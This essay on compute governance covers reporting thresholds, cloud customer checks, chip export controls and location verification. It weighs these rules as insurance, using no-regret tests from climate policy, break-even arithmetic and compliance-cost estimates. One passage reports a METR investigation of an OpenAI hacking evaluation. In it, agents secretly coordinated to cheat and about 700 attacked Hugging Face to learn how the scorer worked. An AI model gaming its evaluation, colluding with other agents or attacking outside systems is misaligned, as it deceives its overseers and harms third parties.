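# What Compute Governance Costs If It Turns Out Not to Be Needed

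## What compute governance is, and what it would mean not to need it

Compute governance is the use of rules about AI chips, data centres and cloud computing to observe, steer or limit AI development. "Compute" is short for computing power, the capacity to do the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run an AI system. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and use themselves or rent out. A government that knows where the chips are and who is renting them, and that can block a sale, has some influence over who builds the most capable systems.

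Supporters often defend compute governance as insurance, worth having even if the emergency it prepares for never arrives. Testing that argument means supposing the emergency never arrives and asking what the rules cost anyway.

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the number of seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision typical of training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Several governments have chosen 10^26 FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which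 legal duties begin.

### Why chips

AI development has three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute) and needs skilled people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating compute, partly because it strongly affects what a system can do. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers spending more. They kept spending because larger training runs reliably produced better models. The rest of the argument is practical and depends on four properties of chips.

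Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and needs a building, permits and a grid connection. But most large data centres do ordinary computing, and an outsider cannot tell which models are running in one unless the owner reports it, which raises privacy problems.

Chips are also excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them. Anyone who wants computing power must buy chips or rent time on somebody else's, and the owner can always cut off access. Nobody can cut off access to a published idea. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

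Chips are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and each type has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. By contrast, nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory has.

Few firms design or make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore reach most of the world's supply, at least while those market shares last.

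Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements. Much of the argument depends on the bottom row. Copies of an existing model are hard to find, so a government has a better chance of intervening successfully while the developer still needs a warehouse full of chips.

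Compute governance could become less effective. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer FLOP, developers may learn to spread training across many sites, and some narrow models could be dangerous at small scale. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and say they disagree among themselves about which compute policies, if any, would be desirable. These limits complicate the case for compute governance as insurance, because a measure can cost as much as before even when it protects less.

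### Four instruments and their legal status

Four measures account for most of the debate, and in December 2026 they stand at very different stages.

- **Reporting duties above a compute threshold** oblige developers to give a government information about very large models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created one at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Duties now in force include California's SB 53, which requires safety disclosures from developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act, under which developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25.
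- **Know-your-customer (KYC) rules** would make cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, establish and record who a customer is before serving them. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, and had issued no final version a year later, when Trump revoked the order behind part of it.
- **Export licences** are government permissions to sell a controlled product, here AI chips, to a foreign buyer. They are in force: the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it still considers Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
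- **Location verification** is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require it for exported AI chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Two of the four may change within weeks. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that members of Congress moved in July to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China for at least 18 months of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation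 ahead of the H200. It also targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, the gap that cloud KYC was meant to close.

House Republicans have since published the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which was still a bill on 8 December. According to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, it would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia and other "countries of concern". It would also cap shipments of the chips it covers to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Location checks would come later, because the committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman,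 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose them.

Reporting duties, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and location verification mainly produce information, whereas export licensing lets the government block a sale. The first three are therefore likely to create paperwork and reduce privacy, while export licensing is likely to reduce trade.

### The insurance comparison

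Whether insurance is worth buying depends on the price and the odds at the time of purchase, not on whether the loss later occurs. Suppose a homeowner pays $1,000 a year to insure a house that would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 400 chance of burning down in any year. The expected payout is $750. The other $250 protects the owner from a ruinous loss, and most people think that a fair trade. The purchase is sensible even in the 399 years out of 400 when the owner gets nothing back. At $5,000 a year, the same policy would be a bad buy, even if the house burned down and the owner came out ahead.

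The burden of compute governance falls on many different people. Chip makers lose sales, cloud providers and their customers have to complete identity checks, developers take on compliance work, and taxpayers fund the salaries of the officials who read the reports. Any benefits would go to almost everybody, including people in countries that had no say in the rules.

The benefit of compute governance would be the ability to act in an emergency: to notice a dangerous training run, to slow development if governments decided they had to, or to keep chips away from someone planning an attack. That makes the measures more like a sprinkler system than fire insurance. Sprinklers reduce the damage but don't compensate anyone for it, and they have to work when a fire starts.

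The comparison with insurance is imperfect. A homeowner chooses the policy and collects on it, but Nvidia's shareholders would be paying, without having agreed to, for protection that mostly benefits other people. Insurers also set prices using long records of fires, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Supporters can therefore justify nearly any premium by imagining a large enough disaster, and critics can dismiss nearly any premium by calling the disaster imaginary. One way to avoid this deadlock is to look for measures that would pay for themselves even if there were never going to be a disaster, which is the no-regret test used in climate policy.

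Years without a crisis are some evidence that the risk is low, but they fall far short of refuting a higher estimate. Suppose one camp puts the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent a year and another at 1 per cent. Ten years without a crisis would have a probability of about 35 per cent on the first estimate and 90 per cent on the second. A neutral observer should therefore raise the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of about 2.6. Even this shift assumes the rules did not help prevent a crisis.

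### Three ways to turn out unnecessary

"We never needed it" can mean three different things, and people who say it seldom specify which.

"Not needed" can mean that the danger was never real. Perhaps AI systems never became able to do catastrophic harm, or never came close to doing it. The measures then had nothing to prevent, and any benefit came from their other effects, such as making cybercrime harder. Critics usually have this version in mind, and it would do the most damage to the credibility of the people who raised the alarm.

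Compute governance can turn out not to be needed because the danger was real but something else dealt with it, such as better training methods or rules on how companies may deploy their models. Sastry and colleagues concede that their case for compute governance does not establish that it is necessary, because other approaches might achieve similar results. They doubt that deployment rules would be enough alone, since thieves can steal a model and run copies out of sight, and a design for a pathogen can do harm far from the computer that produced it. If they are wrong about that, compute governance was a backup, which can be worth having when nobody knows in advance which safeguard will work. The fair complaint is only that the money would have done more good if governments had spent it on the safeguard that worked.

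The absence of a crisis can also mean that the measures prevented one. A developer might drop a reckless training run because it would have to report it, or a criminal group might give up on renting chips when the cloud provider asks for identification. Neither decision leaves much of a trace, so an observer sees the same calm as if there had never been any danger. Refused licences, intercepted shipments, or trouble in countries without such rules could help distinguish the two cases, but this evidence would probably be patchy, and each side could interpret it differently.

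The measures cost the same in all three cases, since a chip maker that loses a sale loses it whether or not the buyer was dangerous, but the benefit differs. Where the measures prevented a disaster, the benefit is the whole of the harm averted, and it would be a mistake to count the cost as waste. The no-crisis world, the assumed future in which no AI slowdown is needed and no misuse crisis occurs, must therefore be one where this would have been true even without the rules.

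### An assumption, not a forecast

Assuming that compute governance is not needed lets us examine its costs on their own. This does not imply that the assumption is likely to be true, and events in 2026 are evidence against it.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents, mostly ones whose tasks turned out to be impossible, found that they could leave messages in a shared software store and began to collaborate on cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. The finer details are less certain than the outline, because staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates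 AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts.

The episode makes it harder to argue that the danger was never real, but it is much weaker evidence that compute governance is the remedy. The agents were running inside an American company's own evaluation, where there was no violation for a customer check, an export licence or a location signal to catch.

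The calls for a slowdown bear more directly on the assumption, because a slowdown is one of the events the insurance is for. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to maintain its export controls.

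Amodei is also an interested party. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf strongly agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harm from AI more likely, but disagreed with him about who should set the pace.

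## How to count the premium, and the no-regret test from climate policy

The insurance argument appeared in climate policy about thirty years before it appeared in AI policy. In the early 1990s governments were discussing limits on carbon dioxide while the size of the threat was still uncertain. In *Buying greenhouse insurance* (1992), the economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels asked how much damage such limits would avoid and what they would cost. They looked for the cheapest combination of cutting emissions, developing new technology and settling the scientific questions sooner. Research was therefore a form of insurance alongside emissions cuts.

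Even the cheapest insurance costs something if the climate never changes. "No-regret" began as a name for measures that avoid this problem altogether.

### What "no-regret" has meant

The no-regret idea first took hold in efforts to cut greenhouse gases, as *Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), a value-for-money (VfM) guide written for the British aid ministry, explains. Energy efficiency was the standard example, because insulating a draughty house saves on fuel even if the theory of global warming is wrong. Planners then borrowed the term for adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change rather than preventing it.

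Adaptation planners liked the no-regret test because their forecasts disagreed so widely. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an engineer in Ghana who consults two climate models about rainfall at the end of the century. One predicts 20 per cent more rain and the other 30 per cent less. A dam designed for the first forecast could be badly oversized under the second, but the engineer can choose a measure that is worthwhile under both without having to decide which forecast is right.

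Definitions of "no-regret" vary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls an adaptation measure no-regret if it brings net social or economic benefits whether or not humans change the climate. *Addressing Human Vulnerability to Climate Change* (Heltberg, Siegel and Jorgensen, 2009) requires net social benefits under all future climate scenarios, including severe change. *Adaptation in the UK* (Ranger, Millner and colleagues, 2010) requires that a measure provide benefits under any scenario and leave later choices open. A footnote adds that the measure may still have costs and trade-offs, so a project could meet this definition and lose money.

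The IPCC's version of the no-regret test is the useful one for the insurance question, because it compares benefits with costs in a world where the danger never appears. By this test, a compute governance measure is no-regret if its benefits at least equal its costs even when no crisis occurs.

### Measures that are cheap, reversible or free

Hallegatte separated several kinds of prudent measure in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), and only one of them is no-regret. The others are reversible strategies, safety margins and "soft" strategies, which rely on institutions and planning rather than construction. (Hallegatte also recommended shorter planning horizons, such as cheaper houses with shorter lives in places that may later flood.)

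Repairing leaks in water pipes is a no-regret strategy. Hallegatte and colleagues say it is almost always a good investment, however the climate changes.

Refusing permission to build on land that might flood is a reversible strategy. If later evidence shows the land is safe, planners can allow building almost immediately, while a town already built there is very hard to move. But refusing costs whatever the land would have earned in the meantime.

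Copenhagen's water managers design the city's drains for 70 per cent more runoff than they handle now, partly because of population growth and partly in case of heavier rain. The extra capacity is inexpensive at the design stage but would be costly to add once the pipes are in the ground.

Hallegatte's (2010) slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, contrast soft strategies (early warning, evacuation and insurance) with sea walls and dikes. A warning system needs staff and upkeep, but a city that turns out not to need it has not spent heavily on construction.

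Some of these measures are reversible rather than no-regret, and the difference matters when adding up their costs. Being able to repeal a compute rule quickly is a real merit, but people will still have paid for the rule until its repeal.

Whether a measure is low-regret can also depend on its setting. Hallegatte and colleagues count sea walls as economically justified in many coastal cities because storm surges threaten those cities even at today's sea level. Watkiss and colleagues warn that large flood defences are not low-regret everywhere, and report that some studies class an option as low-regret and others as high-regret, depending on whether they allow for an uncertain future climate. The claim that know-your-customer rules are no-regret is probably too general to be true or false, since much depends on the rule, the country, and what providers were doing before.

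### Hidden costs and the "low-regret" reply

Some of the options for dealing with flooding in Mumbai would cut losses below their present level even without climate change. Hallegatte asked why nobody has already taken such measures if they pay for themselves. In the slides, Hallegatte suggests imperfect capital markets, fragmented institutions, and the weak political and economic position of the people who get flooded as reasons.

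Watkiss and colleagues list further reasons. Some benefits, such as better health, earn no return for the person who pays. Farming methods that conserve soil can require a farmer to give up some land, or to put in a lot of labour before seeing any gain. People may also lack credit or information, or distrust a new technique.

A believer in no-regret measures sees these reasons as obstacles that a competent government could remove, while a sceptic sees them as costs that the original appraisal left out. The sceptic suspects that the farmer who declined the new method judged it more accurately than the consultant who recommended it. Both are probably right some of the time. But if a government has to train, subsidise and persuade people before they will adopt a measure, it seems clear that the expense of doing so is part of the measure's cost.

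An opportunity cost is what the same land, labour or money would otherwise have produced. In compute governance, engineers who prepare reports for a regulator are not doing other engineering, and that loss does not appear in the regulator's budget. Transaction costs are the effort of arranging, checking and enforcing something. Political costs are harder to measure. A legislature that spends its session on one bill, for example, has less time and goodwill for the next.

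An appraisal can also leave out some of the people who bear the costs. Hallegatte gives the example of stricter building standards in Paris, which would reduce energy use and protect residents from heatwaves. They would also raise construction costs and rents, shrink homes and make housing harder to afford for people of modest means. The standards would count as no-regret in an appraisal that covered only energy bills.

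The usual reply is to settle for "low-regret" options instead of requiring no-regret ones. *Degrees of Change*, a Canadian report on climate warming, describes these as options whose costs are low or negligible, so there would be little regret if they proved unnecessary. Watkiss and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term. Some people use it for measures that would be no-regret if they had no opportunity, policy or transaction costs. Others use it for cheap measures with large future benefits, or for measures that perform reasonably well across many possible climates.

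This is a more honest standard for most compute rules, but "low" has to be relative to something. The comparison has to include the size of the loss a measure insures against, how likely that loss is, and how much the measure would help. If a measure's net cost were compared only with the size of the loss, a wasteful programme costing billions of dollars a year would qualify as low-regret if the catastrophe would cost trillions.

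### The arithmetic

Call everything a measure costs in the no-crisis world its gross premium, C. This includes the opportunity and transaction costs. Call the gains that arrive even in that world, such as less cybercrime, its co-benefits, B. The net premium is what remains:

**Net premium = C − B**

A measure is no-regret if C is no larger than B. Applying this test doesn't require estimating how likely a crisis is or how bad it would be, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about either.

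If C is larger than B, the case for the measure depends on the crisis. Let p be the probability of a crisis, L the loss it would cause, and e the share of that loss the measure would avert. When a crisis comes, the measure saves e times L. Before anybody knows whether one will come, the expected saving is that amount multiplied by p. The measure breaks even when the expected saving equals the net premium, so the break-even probability, p*, is the net premium divided by what the measure would save in a crisis:

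**p\* = (C − B) / (eL)**

Suppose a country makes cloud providers report very large rentals of computing power. (All figures here are invented.) The rule costs society $300 million a year and prevents $100 million a year in fraud, so the net premium is $200 million a year. A crisis would cost $1 trillion, and the rule would avert 1 per cent of that on average, counting crises in which it made no difference, so it would save $10 billion per crisis. Dividing $200 million by $10 billion gives a break-even crisis probability of 2 per cent a year.

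Someone who puts the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent a year should support this rule, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should oppose it. But if the rule would avert only 0.1 per cent of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20 per cent, and both should oppose it. If it prevented $300 million of fraud, the break-even probability would be zero, and neither would have reason to object to its cost. The probability and the dollar amounts must cover the same period, here a year.

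Under the formula, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $1 for certain. Most people consider the gamble worse, which is why they pay more for house insurance than its expected payout. A society that feels the same way about catastrophe should accept a measure at a somewhat lower probability than p*.

The bigger difficulty is that e and L are guesses. Hallegatte and colleagues show how much guesses can matter, using a proposal to spend $20 billion on protecting New Orleans from the strongest class of hurricane. They first estimated the benefits at $1.3 billion to $6 billion, depending on the discount rate, which was too little to justify the project. When they varied the frequency of hurricanes, the cost of a flood, the side effects of building defences, and the weight given to risk and to losses among poor people, the estimates ranged from $0.6 billion to more than $140 billion.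 They concluded that cost-benefit analysis can rarely settle such a decision objectively, but can help people see which assumptions they disagree about.

Very large losses make this worse. As L grows, p* shrinks towards zero, and eventually any measure with some effect looks worth adopting. Climate economists have met the same problem. Hallegatte and colleagues note that giving enough weight to extreme damage can imply that the world should stop all greenhouse gas emissions immediately. The break-even probability is therefore most useful for moderate claims, such as a rule that breaks even at 5 per cent a year, because people can argue about whether 5 per cent is plausible. A break-even figure of one in a billion that comes from assuming an astronomical loss mainly reflects that assumption.

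### Three counting rules

Both sides can distort C and B by choosing what to include, even when every figure is correct. Three rules prevent most of this.

**Money that changes hands is different from value destroyed.** If a chip maker pays the government a $1 million licence fee, that money moves from the company to the treasury, and the country loses only the time both sides spent on the paperwork. A compliance officer's salary also goes to someone, but the country loses the other useful work the officer could have done that year.

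A headline figure for lost revenue can't distinguish a blocked sale that is never replaced from one where the chip goes to another buyer. A chip might cost $10,000 to make, sell for $30,000 and be worth $36,000 to the buyer. If a rule blocks the sale and the maker never produces the chip, the maker's revenue falls by $30,000, but the value destroyed is $26,000, made up of $20,000 of profit and $6,000 of benefit to the buyer. If the chip instead goes to a customer who values it at $33,000 and pays the same price, the maker loses nothing and the world loses $3,000.

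The answer also depends on whose losses count. An American tally would leave out the foreign buyer's $6,000. It would count profit that moved from an American company to a foreign competitor as a loss, while a worldwide tally would treat it as a transfer. Transfers still matter to the people who lose money, so a fair account reports them separately.

**The baseline is what would have happened anyway.** Watkiss and colleagues describe an Ethiopian strategy that short-listed 41 promising options for making farming more resilient to the climate. A review of existing plans and budgets then found that around 38 of them were already in some government plan or programme, so crediting the strategy with the benefits of all 41 would have greatly overstated its effect. Legal Planet's *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, criticizes one approach to funding adaptation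 on similar grounds, calling it "a recipe for doing what you were going to do already" under a new name.

The rule also guards against exaggerated costs. If a cloud provider already checks its customers' identities to prevent payment fraud, a law requiring the same checks adds almost nothing to its costs and prevents almost no additional fraud. A critic who counts the provider's entire fraud budget as a cost of the law makes the same mistake as a supporter who counts all the fraud the provider prevents as a benefit of the law.

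**The premium for AI-safety insurance includes only the costs that nobody would have incurred for another reason.** The most important other reason is rivalry with China. The US government justified its October 2022 chip controls mainly by the military uses of advanced computing, and might well have imposed them even if nobody in Washington had worried about AI escaping human control. To the extent that it would have, the sales they block are a cost of rivalry. If controls cost $10 billion a year, and controls designed only with China in mind would have cost $9 billion, AI safety accounts for the remaining $1 billion.

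This rule is convenient for supporters of compute governance because it removes what may be their largest cost. But if they count only the last $1 billion as a cost of safety, they should count only the extra protection it bought. Alternatively, they could count the full $10 billion as a cost of safety and any advantage over China as a co-benefit. Either method is defensible, but they shouldn't leave out the other $9 billion and still count the advantage it bought.

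Motives are seldom so easy to separate. A bill may pass only because some legislators fear China and others fear AI, when neither group has enough votes alone. No calculation can then correctly divide the cost between the two motives. The best an analyst can do is give two figures, one that attributes the whole cost to safety and one that attributes none of it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

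Much of the benefit of compute governance would be the ability to act later, and economists have a precise account of why that ability has value. The account goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974). *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it.

In an invented example, developing a valley now would bring in $20 million. If left wild, the valley has an equal chance of being worth $30 million or nothing, and everyone will know which in ten years. The wild valley is worth $15 million on average, so a planner who had to make a permanent choice today would develop it.

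But the planner can wait ten years. If the valley proves valuable, it stays wild and is worth $30 million. If it proves worthless, the planner builds then, and the delay reduces the gain from building to $17 million. The average of the two is $23.5 million, which beats building now. A planner who waited but learned nothing would do best to build then, for a gain of $17 million. The $6.5 million difference is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

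This value exists only when there is uncertainty, a step that cannot be undone, and a prospect of learning more. AI policy plausibly meets all three conditions. Option value can be a reason to act as well as to wait. Hallegatte and colleagues recommend adding the value of the options a project creates and subtracting the value of those it destroys. Their example is a government that buys land it has no present use for, because private developers would otherwise build there and remove the choice. A register of large data centres might be worth creating for the same reason. A rule that permanently drove customers to foreign suppliers would destroy an option, because the government would later have less influence over chips.

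The value of keeping the choice open, or option value, is an average over possible futures, taken before anyone knows which will happen. Counting it as a co-benefit would be a mistake, because it could turn an expensive measure into a no-regret one. If the valley proves worthless, the planner who waited ends up with $17 million instead of $20 million, a loss of $3 million, even though waiting was the right decision.

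If no crisis occurs, governments never use their ability to slow AI development, so it provides no benefit, even if it was sensible to have. The formula already counts the value of this ability in e times L, the part of the loss it would avert in a crisis, so adding it to B would count it twice. Information gathered for this purpose does provide a co-benefit when people use it for something else. For example, if electricity planners use a register of data centres to decide where to build power lines, the savings don't depend on a crisis.

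### Where the climate comparison is weak

Climate adaptation can reduce losses that bad weather already causes, an advantage that compute governance mostly lacks. Watkiss and colleagues report that floods and other water disasters cost Nepal an average of about 1.5 per cent of its national income a year, and that a drought in Kenya from 1998 to 2000 cost $2.8 billion. Measures such as warning systems and better-drained fields start to reduce such losses at once, and would still do the job they were designed for if the climate stayed exactly as it is. Watkiss and colleagues cite a review which found that spending on disaster risk brings average benefits of about four times its cost. Their own review of climate services, such as seasonal forecasts, found a similar ratio from current benefits alone.

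Preparing for an AI slowdown has no everyday use, so a government that never needs one gets nothing from the preparation itself. Such measures pass the no-regret test only if they bring some separate benefit. Protection against misuse is closer to the climate case, because criminals already rent computers to commit fraud and attack networks, and a rule meant to stop a catastrophic attack might also stop some ordinary ones.

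Relying on a separate co-benefit makes the argument more awkward. Rural roads help villagers survive droughts and floods, but Watkiss and colleagues point out that many commentators regard such projects as ordinary development and would not fund them from an adaptation budget. Similarly, if no crisis comes, a customer check that pays for itself by reducing fraud is a fraud policy. Its supporters then have to show that it is a reasonable one, because a cheaper check aimed only at fraud might achieve the same reduction. In that case, the extra cost of the broader check would be a premium, even though the check as a whole passed the no-regret test.

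Compute rules also differ from storm drains in that people can try to evade them. A smuggler can relabel a shipment, and a developer can split a training run to stay below a threshold. Evasion reduces e, the share of the loss that a measure averts, while honest companies keep paying to comply. If officials respond with more inspections, C also rises.

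## Compute thresholds and reporting duties: the burden on developers, startups and academics

Reporting duties look like the least burdensome part of compute governance. They block no sales and forbid no training runs, and a high enough threshold exempts nearly every company. They should therefore come closest to a rule that governments wouldn't regret if it proved unnecessary. But the paperwork could still take much longer than governments expect, and a threshold could change what developers choose to build.

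### The 2024 proposal

The US Commerce Department published a detailed plan for such a duty in September 2024, to carry out President Biden's executive order. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a notice from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out the terms.

A company would have had to report if it planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or if it planned to acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26 run in 29 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. The second condition would have covered a cloud provider acquiring a cluster that large, even if it never trained a model of its own.

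Each quarter, the company would email the Bureau a list of any such activities planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with questions about the training run and its security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, it would have to send seven more quarterly emails confirming that it had nothing to report.

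In the notice's paperwork section, the Bureau estimated that all this would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Trade associations divided the hours by 15 and got 333 hours per company. That figure is the minimum, because 15 was the largest number of companies the Bureau expected, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it the maximum. If five companies shared the hours, each would spend 1,000, or about half a year's work for one person.

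Industry groups thought the estimate was too low. The Chamber said its members had found that a report would need staff from computing infrastructure, model development, testing, demand forecasting and legal. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. Neither offered an alternative figure, and both asked for less frequent reports.

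Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours of compliance work in a company's first year. Their estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, which is weak evidence because they differ by a factor of four. Rinehart also quotes an executive who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. This evidence may also be weak, since the executive runs a business that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

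Official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

The paperwork might have cost anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to about $12 million a year, depending on the hours and wages assumed. At $56.40 an hour, a blended wage for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers that Rinehart takes from a Californian study, 5,000 hours cost $282,000 a year. At $395, a market rate for contract software engineers, they cost about $2 million. If all 15 companies needed 1,140 hours each at the higher rate, the total would be $6.8 million, or $12.2 million using the executive's upper figure. Even $12.2 million is less than a tenth of the price of one training run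 at the threshold.

These figures don't include the risk that the reports are stolen. One government office would have held descriptions of how each leading developer protects its model weights, and the Bureau proposed to collect the notifications by email. CCIA asked for a more secure method. A theft could do more damage than years of paperwork, but nobody has a good way to estimate that cost.

They also omit the benefits, including the information the rule would give the government. The Bureau defended the rule largely as a way for defence planners to learn how many American companies could build such models and how secure they were. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) opposed the compute thresholds but agreed that the data would help the government understand the industry's strengths and weaknesses.

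### Five companies and an email

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay about preparing governments to regulate AI if the need arises, describes the burden as essentially one email every few months from each of about five companies.

Five is a plausible number because it falls within the Bureau's range, and the Bureau noted at the time that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. The point about the email is also accurate for a company with nothing to report, which would have had nothing more to do. But for a company in the middle of a large training run, the email would only have been the first step. By the Bureau's estimate, five companies would each have spent an average of 250 hours a quarter.

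Winter and Bullock's claim that the duty is light is better supported. A company that spends more than $100 million on a training run can spare 250 hours a quarter. They also report that none of the AI companies facing the rule objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports. Companies usually complain when a rule would cost them a lot, so the lack of objections is decent evidence that the burden was tolerable for them. It is not evidence about smaller firms, which did not expect to be covered.

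The proposal never took effect. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, and President Trump then revoked the underlying order and froze unfinished rules. The Bureau collected its information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, eight months before the proposal, not under the proposal as Winter and Bullock imply.

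The regulatory agenda that September, covered in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), still listed the proposal by title. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock described it as abandoned. The companies therefore paid to answer one survey, and perhaps to do some preparation, but not to file years of quarterly reports.

### How the newer laws spare small companies

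In the United States, state laws have replaced it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue of about $500 million or more.

A developer below the revenue line has fairly little to do. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It must also report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

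New York allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state also requires larger developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that these companies must register with a new oversight office and pay a share of its running costs. The payment is a transfer from the companies to the state, but the officials' time it helps fund is a real cost.

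Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a duty that neither California nor New York imposes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws apply from 1 January 2027, so only California's was in force in December 2026.

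The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower and no revenue test. A small company that trained a model above the threshold would have to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Winter and Bullock say the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply, calls for considerably more information than the American state laws do.

Most American startups never come near the compute threshold, so their revenue doesn't matter. Under New York's RAISE Act, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), written before New York's final amendments, lists an exemption for universities in the RAISE Act but none in California's law.

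Exempting companies by revenue accounts for their ability to pay but not for the danger of their models. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train one of the largest models in the world and owe only the lighter duties. The exemption therefore lowers compliance costs partly by reducing protection.

Few estimates exist of what these laws cost. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) again used chatbots to estimate how many hours a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the two hourly rates above, the first year would cost a company between $60,000 and $1.1 million. The upper figure is about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

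Those estimates are probably too high for New York's current law, because they are for a June 2025 bill that required outside audits, a requirement the state later dropped. They may be a better guide to Illinois, though they don't deserve much weight.

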